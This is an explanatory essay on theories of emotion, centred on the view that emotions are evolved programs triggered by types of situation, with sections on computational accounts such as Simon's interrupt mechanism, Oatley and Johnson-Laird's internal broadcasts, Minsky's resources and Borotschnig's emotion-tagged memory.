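# Are emotions programs triggered by situations, and could a non-human mind have more complex ones?

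## What an emotion consists of, and what is in dispute

Emotions such as fear, anger, grief, joy and disgust are fairly brief responses to events that matter to the creature having them, in which body, attention, behaviour and experience tend to change together. Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about what emotions are. One influential view treats an emotion as a kind of program, a coordinated set of internal changes and behaviours that a particular type of situation switches on. If that is right, nothing obvious limits emotions to the ones humans have. An animal or a machine that faced other situations and had other parts to coordinate might have emotions with no human counterpart, and some of those might be more complex than any human one. Two rival views have different implications. One holds that people assemble their emotions with the help of concepts they have learned, and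 the other that an emotion is essentially something felt.

### The parts of one episode

A person walking home alone at night hears footsteps behind them. *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions* (Tooby and Cosmides, 2008) describes what happens in a very similar case. Sounds that the walker would normally ignore become sharp. The walker needs less evidence than usual to react as if to a threat, which catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms. Hunger and yesterday's worries fade. Odd corners start to look like hiding places. Blood leaves the gut, adrenaline rises, and the heart speeds up or slows down depending on whether the situation calls for running or keeping still. The walker may cry out or be unable to speak.

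The trigger is a type of situation as the walker interprets it, in this case that someone may be following. The same footsteps on a crowded pavement at noon would trigger nothing. Evaluation, which psychologists usually call appraisal, produces this interpretation from the dark, the empty street and the footsteps. The bodily changes follow, along with an action tendency, which is a readiness to pursue one kind of aim. The walker's aim is to get away from danger, and running, crossing the road or ringing a stranger's doorbell would all serve it. A display is a change that others can perceive, such as widened eyes or a cry. The feeling is the conscious experience of being frightened.

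The psychologist Klaus Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, assigns each part except the trigger a function of its own.

| Part | In the walker | Function, according to Scherer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "Someone may be following me" | Assessing objects and events |
| Bodily change | Adrenaline, altered heart rate | Regulating the body's systems |
| Action tendency | Readiness to get away | Preparing and directing action |
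| Display | Widened eyes, a cry | Communicating reactions and intentions |
| Feeling | The experience of fright | Monitoring one's own state and dealings with the world |

These systems usually run more or less independently. Scherer defines an emotion as an episode in which most or all of them change together because the organism has evaluated an event as relevant to its major concerns. The event can be internal, such as a memory.

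This list of parts is not standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) uses the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear, and counts the narrowing of attention as a separate part. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher Christine Tappolet describes a woman who opens her fridge and finds spoiled food. The woman's reaction has much the same parts with different contents: nausea, a slowing heart, a wrinkled nose, thoughts about how to get rid of the food and a strong wish not to touch it.

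Researchers roughly agree on the components of an emotion. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino, in the *Introduction to Volume I* of the handbook *Emotion Theory*, compares them to the ingredients of a recipe and concedes that researchers have no shared understanding of what the dish is. Barrett and Westlin (2021) warn newcomers that theorists even disagree about where emotion ends and mood or reward begins. The central difficulty, which philosophers call the "problem of parts", is determining which components are the emotion and which are only its causes or effects.

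Some of this is a disagreement about words. Scherer thinks that William James, whose question "What is an emotion?" opened the modern debate in 1884, was really asking what a feeling is. But which part is called the emotion also determines what an emotion can explain. If the walker's fear is the experience of a pounding heart, it begins after the body has started to react and cannot have made the heart pound. If the fear is a mechanism that changed the heartbeat, sharpened the hearing and readied the legs, it explains all of these, and the experience is another of its effects. The choice also affects which cases count as fear. If the walker trembles, hides and scans the street but sincerely reports feeling nothing, Tooby and Cosmides would count that as fear, and a theorist who identifies emotions with feelings would not.

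### Feeling, evaluation, motivation

The Stanford entry sorts theories into three traditions by which part of an emotion they treat as most basic. The oldest identifies an emotion with a feeling, and it dominated from ancient Greece until about 1900. In James's version, the best known, the walker hears the steps, the body reacts directly, and the experience of that reaction is the fear. He argued that people are afraid because they tremble, not the other way round. This explains what fear feels like better than it explains what fear is about, since the walker fears the stranger behind them and not their own pulse. The physiologist Walter Cannon added in 1929 that the internal organs react too similarly in fear and anger to tell the two apart. It is still an open question whether each emotion has its own pattern of bodily changes.

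In the evaluative tradition, a state counts as fear because it presents something as dangerous. Philosophers such as Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum identified emotions with judgments, while psychologists, following Magda Arnold's work of 1960, have more often treated the evaluation as the emotion's cause. Both views help explain how a fear can be mistaken or reasonable. But a passenger can judge flying to be safe and still be terrified, and mice and infants seem to feel fear without having any concept of danger. Several philosophers have therefore argued that emotions are closer to perceptions than to judgments. On this view, the passenger's fear resembles seeing a straight pencil as bent. Bennett Helm objects that seeing the pencil as bent is not irrational, whereas there seems to be something irrational about a fear that one believes to be groundless.

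The motivational tradition starts from what emotions do. John Dewey objected in the 1890s that if people are angry because they strike, anger cannot explain the striking. Nico Frijda, a psychologist, later identified emotions with action tendencies that take precedence over whatever else is going on. Scarantino calls them "behavioral programs", which make a range of actions with the same goal more likely, whether or not the person feels anything. The Stanford entry also places Tooby and Cosmides in this tradition. They define an emotion as a superordinate program, one that directs many others.

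Grief and joy are hard for this tradition to explain, because grief seems to drain the readiness to act and joy leaves nearly every action open. Tappolet reports the standard reply, that joy has the very general goal of engaging with the world and grief has the goal of withdrawing from it. She doubts that this reply works for regret or relief, which concern past events that nobody can change, and her doubt seems reasonable. An emotion program, meaning a mechanism that coordinates many processes to deal with one kind of problem, can explain such emotions somewhat better than a bare action tendency can. It can direct memory and learning as well as action, and regret plausibly affects both memory and learning.

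Most recent theories combine ideas from more than one tradition. Constructionism, for example, draws on the feeling and evaluative traditions. It is the view that each instance of emotion is assembled from general ingredients with the help of learned concepts. Constructionists reject a claim shared by all the motivational theories, that a fear mechanism produces the racing heart and wide eyes.

### Reflexes, drives and moods

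Flinching at a loud bang is a reflex. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* distinguishes reflexes from emotions because a startle or an eye-blink follows its stimulus directly, while an evaluation comes between an event and an emotion. One employee reacts to a redundancy notice with anger and another with joy, depending on how each evaluates it. Reflexes and emotions also differ in the behaviour they produce. A flinch is one movement, more or less the same every time, while fear sets a goal that can be reached through different movements. Scarantino notes that early twentieth-century psychologists introduced the concept of motivation to account for such goal-driven behaviour, which chains of reflexes could not explain.

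Drives such as hunger are harder to distinguish from emotions. The textbook chapter *What is an Emotion?* does it by requiring an eliciting event. Something has to happen to make a person afraid, but hunger needs no such event. Tooby and Cosmides reject the distinction, at least for strong drives. They argue that low blood sugar is a sign of a situation (running out of food), and that intense hunger takes over attention and goals much as fear does. They suspect that the distinction is left over from an outdated habit of separating survival needs from the other things natural selection acts on, such as finding mates. On a strict program view, this argument is hard to fault. Anyone who finds it absurd to call hunger an emotion probably thinks that an emotion requires something besides coordination.

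Moods differ from emotions in what they are about and how long they last. The walker is afraid of whoever is behind them, but a person can be gloomy all week about nothing in particular. Scherer describes moods as diffuse states, often without an apparent cause, that can last for hours or days and involve little synchronization of the body's systems. An emotion has to be short because it mobilizes so much at once. Scherer writes that moods are generally low in intensity, but in the accompanying ratings he gives them medium intensity and a high impact on behaviour, which makes the contrast with emotions a little weaker than his prose suggests.

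Philosophers disagree about whether moods lack an object. Peter Goldie held that their object is the whole world. Tooby and Cosmides treat the difference between moods and emotions as one of degree. Some types of situation share much of their structure from one occurrence to the next, while others, such as "something unexpectedly good has happened", share very little. In their view, what people call moods are the programs for situations that share little structure, and these programs have few specialized adjustments to make.

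Emotion words can describe either an episode of emotion or a disposition to have such episodes. "She is afraid of dogs" can be true of a woman who is asleep, because it describes a disposition. The theories discussed here are mainly about episodes.

### Valence and arousal

Researchers often describe emotional states on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated or subdued it is. Contentment is pleasant and subdued, elation is pleasant and activated, and the walker's fear is unpleasant and highly activated. Many constructionists consider a person's position on the two scales a basic ingredient of emotion. People always have such a position, even when they aren't having an emotion, and it roughly indicates how things are going for them.

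Ratings on these two scales are not enough to identify an emotion. Fear and anger sit next to each other on the circular chart that psychologists use to plot the scales, yet fear prepares a person to escape and anger prepares them to attack. The main candidates for what distinguishes them are the evaluation, the action tendency and the concept the person uses to categorize the state.

Valence and arousal each have more than one meaning. Scarantino summarizes work by Giovanna Colombetti and Peter Kuppens, who find three meanings of valence in the literature: how good or bad the state feels, whether behaviour goes towards something or away from it, and whether the evaluation behind the emotion was favourable. Anger usually feels bad but drives people towards its target, so the first two meanings can conflict. Arousal can mean feeling activated or being physiologically activated, and a walker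 who freezes may feel intensely activated while their heart slows. Researchers have variously proposed that valence and arousal are independent, that one rises with the other, and that arousal is highest at both extremes of valence. Colombetti and Kuppens judge that there is not yet enough evidence to decide between these proposals. Below, both words refer to the experienced or reported quality of a state unless a source measures something else.

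### The two questions

One question is whether an emotion is anything more than an emotion program. If it is, explaining what triggers the program and how it then coordinates everything else would not fully explain the emotion. The explanation might also have to include that the creature feels the emotion, or that it applies a concept such as "fear" to what is happening to it. If an emotion is only a program, any system with the right sort of program has the emotion, whatever the system is made of.

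The other question is what determines how many emotions a mind can have and how complex they can be. According to the program view, a mind has one emotion for each type of situation that recurred in its history, came with recognizable signs and went badly unless many processes worked together. Each emotion is as complex as its situation requires. Tooby and Cosmides expect jealousy to be far more complex than a surge of joy, because infidelity involves a rival, a damaged reputation and a past to reinterpret, while pieces of unexpected good news have little in common beyond being good.

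Theorists who put evaluation first count emotions differently. Scherer holds that there are as many emotions as there are distinguishable profiles of evaluation with matching patterns of response. He and his colleagues list sixteen separate checks that a person may make on an event, such as whether it was expected and whether the person can cope with it. If each check had only two outcomes and every combination occurred, there would be 2^16, or 65,536, profiles, compared with the six to fourteen "basic" emotions on the usual lists. Many combinations may never arise, or may produce the same response, and Scherer thinks that nobody could establish the true number in practice. On this view, a mind would have emotions that humans lack if it checked events for properties that humans never consider.

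For constructionists, a mind's concepts limit the emotions it can have. Tappolet cites *song*, a word the Ifaluk people of Micronesia use for a kind of moral admonition without a wish for revenge, and the Japanese *amae*, a pleasurable feeling of dependence. If concepts help to make emotions, then properly learning such a word can add to the emotions a person can have, and a non-human mind with finer concepts could have finer emotions without a new mechanism for coordinating its parts.

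If emotions are essentially felt, how many kinds a mind can have depends on how many kinds of experience it is capable of, and an emotion is as complex as the experience. Tappolet lists as an open problem in the field whether artificial systems that cannot experience anything could still have emotions. Someone who identifies emotions with feelings has to say that such systems could not, however elaborate their programs.

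## The view that emotions are programs triggered by situations

In the simplest version of the program view, a type of situation makes a group of behaviours more likely, and nothing inside the creature matters. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner defined emotion in roughly this way in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), as a temporary change in how likely a person is to produce a set of responses.

In a text put online by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2014), Skinner describes a man with an excessive fear of dead birds. When the man comes across one, he turns pale and sweats, and his pulse changes. A list of conditioned reflexes would fully describe the phobia if nothing else happened, but he also runs away or calls for someone to remove the bird. He stops eating his dinner, jokes less and jumps at sudden noises, and he is liable to mistake an old hat on the ground for another dead bird. Skinner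 concluded that a full account of the phobia would have to describe everything the man is disposed to do. The mistake about the hat means that fear changes what the man sees as well as how he reacts to it.

Skinner called emotions "fictional causes", so he would not say that the fear causes any of this. On his view, when a man neglects his failing business, the cause is whatever has gone wrong with the business, not his anxiety. "Anxious" only classifies the neglect. His reason was partly practical, since naming the man's anxiety doesn't help him unless someone finds out what produced it.

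Ethologists, who study animal behaviour in natural conditions, explained instincts in a similar way. JoVE's *Fixed Action Patterns* describes the standard example. A male stickleback guarding a nest attacks other males, which have red bellies in the breeding season. He also attacks a crude model that looks little like a fish if its underside is red, but ignores a realistic model without any red. Ethologists call the red a sign stimulus. They supposed that a mechanism in the nervous system responds to it and triggers the attack, which usually runs to completion once started.

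### Where the simple version fails

Human emotions fit this scheme badly, partly because people hide them. Skinner answered that an angry man may never act on his anger, but other people can infer it from minor responses that go with anger or from how he has behaved on similar occasions. This works well enough for an employee who smiles at an insulting boss while gripping a pen too hard.

Skinner's account works less well for a patient who is awake on the operating table after a drug has paralysed every muscle they could use to move. The patient may be terrified, yet the probability of their running or crying out is zero. Skinner could point to the patient's pulse, but he had already argued that such reflexes are only part of a phobia. He could also say that the patient would struggle if the drug wore off, but something inside the patient must make that true, and Skinner did not want to look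 for explanations there.

Fear can also cause paralysis without any drug. Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, quote the psychiatrist Isaac Marks on people who froze while an animal or another person attacked them. Survivors describe being unable to move or scream and feeling little pain, and they often remember the attack in detail. Marks cites a 1979 study in which more than half of rape victims reported this paralysis.

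The most serious difficulty is that freezing, running away and fighting back are all ordinary effects of fear, but they have no movements in common. A list of the responses that fear strengthens would include several that nobody can perform at the same time. All of them can keep a person from harm, and Skinner came close to this point. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 10* quotations, he explains that responses vary together in an emotion partly because they have a common consequence, and that evolution must account for the grouping where the responses are unlearned. But a shared consequence cannot select one response over another when a lion appears. That requires a mechanism. On the stronger version of the program view, the emotion is that mechanism.

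### Why a mind would need such programs

Cosmides and Tooby's argument for these mechanisms is evolutionary, and starts from the claim that one tool rarely does two jobs well. A corkscrew makes a poor cup, and good standards for choosing food are useless for choosing a mate. Natural selection should therefore have produced many specialized programs, such as those for recognizing faces, finding food, managing sleep and watching for predators, each responding to its own cues in the environment.

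Programs that work well separately can interfere with each other when they run together. Sleep and escape require opposite states of the body, so something has to shut down the sleep programs when a lion approaches, even if the person is tired. Other problems require several programs to change at once, as when a person who may be in danger needs both sharper hearing and a different heart rate.

The best combination of programs depends on the situation, and in the situations that mattered to human ancestors, certain features tended to occur together. Predators used darkness and cover. Sexual infidelity tended to involve a rival with allies, a higher chance of violence, some chance that the rival had fathered a child, and a loss of reputation that invited challenges from others. No individual could have observed all of this at the time, but people whose reactions happened to suit the usual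 pattern left more descendants on average. According to Cosmides and Tooby, this selection over many generations built a superordinate program for each such situation, which detects the situation and sets the other programs to suit it. They call these superordinate programs emotions.

They add that selection builds such a program only where mistakes do serious harm. If the mind's programs can run at the same time without conflict, no emotion evolves, and people stay emotionally neutral.

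The detector that triggers the program should often give false alarms. Suppose walking under a tree saves effort *B*, meeting a predator there does harm *C*, and the probability of a predator is *p*. Walking under the tree is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pC*. Cosmides and Tooby consider a tree that is 98% likely to be safe, so *p* is 0.02 and the walker should go round the tree whenever *C* is more than 49 times *B*. The harm of being eaten is far more than 49 times the effort of a few extra steps, so a well-designed detector reacts even to trees that almost certainly hide no predator. Much fear that looks irrational may come from a rule of this kind.

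The argument gives good reason to think that a mind with many parts needs coordination, but weaker reason to think that the coordination comes from a separate evolved program for each situation. The psychologist Agnes Moors has proposed that a single mechanism produces all behaviour by comparing the available actions by the value of their outcomes and their likelihood of success. In Moors's account, emotional behaviour is urgent and hard to suppress because it serves very high-ranking goals, such as staying alive.

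Sznycer, Cosmides and Tooby, in *Adaptationism Carves Emotions at Their Functional Joints*, reply that Moors's mechanism is too general to be informative, since it covers choosing between apples and bananas as well as terror at a lion. They also argue that it leaves out guilt and gratitude, whose main function, in their view, is to revise how much one values another person, not to choose an action. The best support for their position is Cosmides and Tooby's point about incest. Its harmful effects on children are hard to notice without a controlled study, so a mechanism that relied on an individual's own estimates of value would be unlikely to avoid it. That reasoning applies wherever people are unlikely to discover the relevant facts in their lifetime. It is less persuasive about lions, which people can learn to avoid by watching what happens to others.

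### What fear of being stalked changes

Cosmides and Tooby's main example resembles the one about the walker who hears footsteps at night, except that the stalker may also be an animal. They list ten kinds of change.

| What changes | In fear of being stalked |
|---|---|
| Perception and attention | Creaks and rustling stand out, and less evidence is enough to suggest a threat |
| Goals | Safety comes first, while hunger, thirst, pain and the wish to charm a possible partner recede |
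| Information sought | Where is my baby? Who nearby could protect me? |
| Concepts | Places become "safe" or "dangerous", and a closet or a tree becomes a hiding place |
| Memory | Where was that tree I climbed? Did my enemy look at me furtively last time? |
| Communication | An alarm cry or an inability to speak, and perhaps a fearful face |
| Inference | Has the lion seen me? Has it eaten recently? |
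| Learning | A real attack may change the person's reactions for life |
| Physiology | Blood leaves the gut, adrenaline rises, and the heart speeds up or slows down |
| Rules for behaviour | Hiding, flight, self-defence or immobility becomes more likely, depending on the threat |

On this view, fear is a whole set of changes, so a person can still be afraid when several of them are missing. A paralysed patient cannot run or cry out, but their attention, memory and goals can still be those of a frightened person. An employee who hides his anger suppresses one or two of the changes that anger causes, but the rest still occur.

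The list also suggests why fear leads to such different behavior. A person has a reason to stay still if they infer that the lion has not seen them, and to run if they infer that it has. Cosmides and Tooby propose that this inference, which Skinner's definition did not allow for, may automatically determine whether the person freezes or bolts.

If the configuration defines the emotion, ordinary words may be a poor guide to how many emotions there are. Sznycer and colleagues suspect that fear of predators and fear of losing a friend are separate programs. Someone about to lose a friend needs to notice how the friend is reacting to them, find out who else the friend has been seeing, remember when they last let the friend down and become more willing to help, rather than hear better or find an escape route. Sznycer and colleagues accept that this is an empirical question, and they would count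 one emotion with two detectors if both threats produced the same configuration.

Their definition also includes some states that few people would call emotions. One is the malaise of an infection, in which moving feels exhausting although the body has plenty of energy in reserve. Cosmides and Tooby even include coma, because it can occur without damage to the motor system and keeps a badly injured person from moving and making the injury worse. Including these states is consistent with their definition, but it is also a reason to doubt that the definition captures what most people want a theory of emotion to explain.

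### The same aim, different movements

Some theorists think emotion programs are less flexible than this. Paul Ekman, known for his research on facial expressions, described programs that set off rapid, automatic changes in the face and body. He left out action tendencies, partly because learning can easily override them and partly because it is hard to say what amusement or relief prepares anyone to do. Scarantino, in *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*, objects that a program with fixed outputs is an implausible solution to a problem as varied as danger. Researchers have also found little evidence that each emotion produces one fixed set of bodily responses.

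In 1986, Nico Frijda proposed an alternative that identifies emotions with states of action readiness, such as action tendencies. Anger is a readiness to attack, in the broad sense of removing whatever stands in the way, so shouting, slander and a report to the police can all come from the same anger. By itself, this definition would count far too many things as emotional, including, in Scarantino's example, his own tendency to order spicy food in Thai restaurants. According to Frijda, a tendency is emotional only when it has "control precedence", meaning it interrupts other activities, makes the person look for a chance to act, prepares mind and body, and persists when interrupted.

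Scarantino, in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, builds on this idea with a story about two men called Matt who meet an escaped tiger at a circus. Both believe the tiger is dangerous and want to get away, and both run. Twin Matt, a marine trained not to become afraid, remembers where the exit is and picks up a small child on the way. When he finds the door locked, he recalls a documentary that recommended standing still, and does so. Regular Matt, who works in a bank, forgets the exit he has just come through, mistakes a shadow for a second tiger and tramples the child. He has seen the same documentary but cannot make himself stand still, and he climbs a small tree that the tiger can easily reach.

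Scarantino concludes that a belief and a desire are not enough to explain emotional action, since the two men share them. He rejects the possible objection that Regular Matt has a stronger desire to escape. He measures a desire's strength by which other desires it can override, and both men drop everything and run, so their desires are equally strong. He argues instead that the aim of reaching safety has taken priority in Regular Matt's mind and restricts his access to everything else he knows.

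In Scarantino's two-level theory, an emotion sets an abstract goal and gives it priority, such as staying safe in fear, removing an obstruction in anger or making up for bad behaviour in guilt. General-purpose reasoning then works out how to reach the goal and whether pursuing it fits the person's other aims. An employee whose boss insults him in a meeting might slap the boss at once. He might instead spend the night imagining the slap and write a letter of complaint in the morning, which still counts as acting from anger if the angry tendency has lasted until then. Or he might decide that his career matters more and let the tendency die out. The same goal had priority when the anger began in all three cases, even though he acts differently in the first two and does nothing in the third.

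The goal of an emotion is to change the situation rather than the feeling. People who fear a tiger look for an exit, though a calming pill might work as well if they only wanted to stop being afraid. Scarantino uses this example to argue against the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who holds that an unpleasant emotion works as a command to end itself.

Frijda identifies the emotion with the state of readiness, while Scarantino identifies it with the mechanism that produces the state. For Scarantino, the mechanism's function is to achieve its goal when the right kind of situation is present. Fear exists because reaching safety in the presence of danger benefited earlier creatures, so fear without danger is a malfunction. The definition does not require legs, a face or a feeling, and Scarantino allows that sea slugs, which may well have no experiences, could have states of this kind.

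One weakness of Scarantino's theory is that a goal and a priority do not determine what a frightened creature will do. He says fear makes it hard for Regular Matt to stand still, and he also lists freezing among the things frightened people do. Both are true, but his theory needs something like Cosmides and Tooby's inference about the lion to explain when each happens.

### Emotions that prompt no evident action

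Emotions that don't appear to make people do anything seem hard to explain with a theory based on readiness to act. Scarantino gives the standard reply for grief, that its goal is to withdraw from the world. That does not fit regret so well, but Frijda answers that readiness can be mental. People who regret a decision are ready to go back over it, imagine what would have happened otherwise and wish they had chosen differently, and these activities take priority over others much as the urge to run does. Similarly, he says a grieving person cannot bring anyone back, but thinks about the dead person constantly and remembers what they did together.

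The two accounts of grief are hard to reconcile. The view that grief is a general withdrawal still has to explain why it focuses so intensely on one person, while the view that it is a readiness to remember that person has to explain why grieving people neglect meals and leave the phone unanswered. One program might do both, or "grief" might cover two states. Defining the emotion by a single goal makes it hard to tell which.

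Cosmides and Tooby can explain emotions that prompt no obvious behavior more easily, because their programs don't have to end in action. They call guilt, grief, depression, shame and gratitude "recalibrational" emotions, which mainly revise stored estimates of what things and people are worth. For example, a woman might share meat on the assumption that her sister is doing well, and then find her sick and starving. Guilt makes the woman go back over what she could have done, which changes how she will weigh her sister's needs against her own. Regret works similarly, since the unpleasantness of learning that a rejected option would have turned out well adjusts later choices. This account of regret is more satisfying than calling it a readiness to ruminate, because it explains what the rumination is for.

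Awe raises a different problem. Frijda and W. Gerrod Parrott (2011) suggested that it includes a readiness to submit, which signals to something powerful that one will not challenge it. Submission makes sense in front of a king but has no effect on a mountain, so the reaction to a mountain would have to be a misfire or a by-product of how people respond to powerful individuals. Frijda and Parrott also found the same readiness to submit in shame, admiration and humility. Since these emotions share this readiness, it cannot distinguish them, and the difference has to come from how the person evaluates the situation.

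The enjoyment of music may be the hardest case for this view. Frijda holds that art generally prompts mental activity, such as becoming absorbed in a work, contemplating it and later reminiscing about it. A listener who puts down a book when a favourite piece begins, and then replays the piece, shows something like control precedence. Cosmides and Tooby include the appreciation of beauty among the states that might count as emotions, but they do not say what recurring problem it solved. It is hard to think of a problem solved by enjoying music on which survival or reproduction depended.

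They do suggest that people can imagine a situation and set off its emotion program without the usual behaviour, which lets people judge a plan before carrying it out. A horror film or sad song could engage the same system, so a film could frighten an audience without making them leave their seats. This explains borrowed emotions, such as sadness at a sad song, better than it explains the pleasure of a fugue. The program view could reasonably treat that pleasure as a by-product of programs that evolved for something else, though a theory that relies on by-products too often stops explaining much.

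### Functions invented after the fact

Critics of evolutionary psychology have long complained that anyone can invent a function for a trait already known to exist. Cosmides and Tooby's discussion of grief illustrates the problem. They suggest that grief is so intense because the thought of a child's death has to be painful enough to deter people from risking it, which would make real grief a by-product of the ability to imagine loss. They also suggest, as an alternative or an addition, that its intensity helps parents revise the choices that led to the death. Both explanations are plausible, but they were easy to produce, and because each was made to fit the intensity of grief, we can't use that intensity to choose between them.

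The method they recommend is meant to prevent this. Researchers would first reconstruct the ancestral situation, then work out how a mechanism for dealing with it should be designed, and only then look for that design in people. The method works only if the second step produces a prediction that nobody has checked and that other theories do not make.

Sznycer and colleagues report two predictions they consider successful. If shame evolved to defend against being devalued by others, the shame people feel when they imagine an act should match how badly others think of someone who does it. The two matched both within and across cultures, while anxiety and sadness did not predict others' opinions. If anger evolved to bargain for better treatment, stronger men should anger more easily, because in ancestral conditions they could do more harm. Men with greater upper-body strength did become angry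 more easily and more often, felt more entitled to better treatment, and got their way in conflicts more often.

The result for shame is more impressive because it distinguishes shame from similar unpleasant emotions. Neither result shows that the mechanism evolved for its proposed purpose, since learning could explain both. People learn what their neighbours despise, and strong men may learn that anger gets them what they want, as Skinner would have expected. A link between strength and anger in men whose strength had never won them anything would be better evidence.

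Emotions could be programs even if they are learned, so their origin matters less here than the dispute suggests. Scarantino thinks that guilt, gratitude and contempt include mechanisms that cultural selection produced in response to problems such as repairing a damaged relationship. The objection about invented functions challenges claims about the history of emotions. Many of those claims could be false and a program view could still be right about how fear works now.

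A theory that treats emotions as programs would still need to make predictions that could fail. Moors complains that defenders of action tendencies protect the idea by describing the tendencies more broadly. Anger sometimes makes people avoid a colleague instead of confronting her, and a theorist can accommodate this by redefining anger as a tendency to respond negatively to an obstruction. Almost any angry behaviour then fits, so the theory no longer predicts what an angry person will do. Scarantino accepts that researchers have to specify in advance, for a given context, which behaviours would express a tendency and which would count against it.

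Cosmides and Tooby's version makes some riskier predictions. It implies that some emotions may have no common name, such as a hunting state in which people hear better, read their companions' minds better and lose the wish to talk even before any prey is in sight. It also implies that fear should improve some kinds of reasoning and leave others unchanged. In 2000 they were testing whether fear affects reasoning about precautions in particular, and whether losing a competition affects how well people detect bluffs.

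Shame ratings and measurements of strength provide little evidence about the central claim, which is about coordination. A direct test would measure several rows of the table in the same people at the same time, first under threat from a predator and then under threat of losing a friend. If hearing, memory and curiosity changed in the same way both times, Sznycer and colleagues would have to count one fear instead of two. If they did not change together at all, it would be hard to argue that a single program controlled them.

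## How an emotion could work as a control signal inside a mind

If fear changes hearing, memory and goals at once, something has to signal danger to the systems responsible for each. Since the 1960s, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several mechanisms for this, most in enough detail that we can examine their inputs, outputs and failures.

### Simon's interrupt

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed one of the earliest accounts of emotion as a control signal. He wrote *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) in response to a critic who complained that computer models of thinking pursued one goal at a time and had no emotions.

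Simon assumed that people can attend to only a few things at once. A mind like that can still meet many needs, without emotion, by putting them in a queue. It works on one goal until it has succeeded, done well enough, run out of time or run out of ideas, and then starts on the next. But a queue works only if each need arises well before it becomes urgent. Someone who smells smoke while writing a letter has to deal with the fire before finishing the letter.

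Simon's solution was an interrupt mechanism that constantly monitors for anything urgent and can suspend whatever the person is doing when it detects something. The trigger may be a sudden noise, a bodily need that has passed a threshold or a worrying memory. New goals then replace the old ones, often with a surge of bodily arousal. The response can be elaborate, as when a trained soldier hears approaching aircraft.

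The mechanism fails when the alarm keeps sounding, because each new alarm interrupts the response to the last one. Someone who restarts their escape from a fire at every crackle may never reach the door. Regular Matt may have had this problem when he met the tiger and forgot the exit he had just used.

Simon expected emotion to fade as a situation becomes familiar. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled one can ride and talk with little interruption or agitation. Simon admitted that his theory could not predict whether emotion also fades as people gain social experience. They learn to anticipate how others will behave, which should calm them, but they also learn to notice more looks and remarks that deserve a reaction.

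A larger problem is that treating emotion as an interrupt explains why one activity stops but not much about what the person does next. A ringing phone can also interrupt someone writing a letter without frightening them, and people can feel happy that their work is going well without being interrupted. Simon also doubted that his theory covered the intense emotion people can feel when listening to music.

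### A broadcast with no outside audience

The psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird developed Simon's idea into a theory of particular emotions. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (1987), they pointed out that an emotion can last long after the event that interrupted someone. They pictured the mind as many partly independent processors, each with its own goal, which exchange two kinds of message. Some messages have content, such as the information that a door has just opened. Others are internal broadcasts, simple messages without content that spread throughout the mind like a hormone. A broadcast changes how all the processors work by putting them into one of a few modes and keeping them there.

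The mind broadcasts an emotion signal at a juncture in a plan, usually when the person's estimate of the plan's chance of success changes, whether or not they are aware of the change. Oatley and Johnson-Laird listed five such junctures.

| Emotion | What has happened | What the mode favours |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Steps in the plan are succeeding | Carrying on, with small adjustments |
| Sadness | A major plan has failed, or an active goal is lost | Doing nothing, or looking for a new plan |
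| Anxiety | Something threatens the person's safety | Stopping, watching, escaping |
| Anger | Something is blocking an active plan | Trying harder or attacking |
| Disgust | Something tastes wrong | Rejecting it or withdrawing |

An emotion signal of this kind is broadcast only to parts of the same mind. Suppose a writer learns that a publisher has cancelled her book. The sadness signal stops her from planning chapter nine and frees her to look for something else to do, whether or not she sighs or tells anyone. Oatley and Johnson-Laird thought that emotions also help people coordinate with each other, but counted that as a separate function.

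Happiness also has a function inside the mind. An experienced programmer who finds a bug usually knows what sort of fix it needs, so the problem stays local and the happy mode continues. A novice whose computer gives no response doesn't know whether the mistake is small, whether the next key will make it worse or whether learning the system is worth the trouble. The difficulty then affects the whole plan, and the novice becomes anxious or angry.

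Tooby and Cosmides suggest that a signal without content can have wide effects because each receiving program has its own rules for responding to each emotion's signal. The hearing system, for example, would lower its threshold for suspicious sounds when the fear signal arrives. A fire bell works similarly, since it carries no instructions but the staff already know what to do when it rings. The drawback is that the rules must exist beforehand, so a broadcast cannot produce a response that the receivers have never learned or inherited.

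A broadcast can also put a person in an emotional state they don't understand or even notice. Someone may feel low without knowing why, or lean forward and raise their voice without feeling angry until another person asks what is wrong. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's explanation, the mode starts before the person receives any message with content about what the emotion concerns. A mind can also swing between two modes without settling into either.

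The theory is a design more than a finding, and the researchers who proposed it said that the system would need to be simulated before anyone could fully specify how it works. Their choice of five modes is also doubtful. They based it partly on facial expressions that people across cultures recognize, which are odd evidence for a signal that other people can't receive. This method would also miss any mode that has no matching facial expression.

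### Minsky's resources

Marvin Minsky, another founder of artificial intelligence, described the mind in *The Emotion Machine* (2006) as a large collection of resources, such as ways of perceiving, remembering and planning. In his account, each emotional state results from switching some resources on and others off, rather than from choosing a mode from a short list. Anger switches on resources for fast and forceful action and switches off some of those for caution and sympathy. In *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence*, Borotschnig (2025) summarizes Minsky's view that emotions are modes of thinking that help to solve problems.

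Minsky's view allows many more emotional states than five. It also removes any sharp line between emotion and thought, because someone who gives up on a direct proof and starts looking for an analogy has switched mental resources too. Minsky welcomed this, but without that line it is hard to explain why anger is an emotion and long division is not. The view also suggests why some emotions are hard to leave, since if anger switches off caution, it removes one of the things that might have ended the anger.

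### A cheap substitute for thinking it through

Borotschnig proposes that emotions evolved as shortcuts for situations where working out the consequences of every option would take too long or use too much energy. In his model, memory stores each event with a tag recording the emotion that went with it. When a new situation resembles an old one, the mind reuses the old tag, combines it with current needs such as hunger, and leans towards some actions and away from others. For example, a man who was once bitten by a dog can cross the road to avoid another dog without estimating how likely it is to bite.

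The shortcut goes wrong when the resemblance is misleading. An employee may distrust a new manager who talks like a harsh teacher from school. Psychologists call this transference, and people often don't notice they are doing it.

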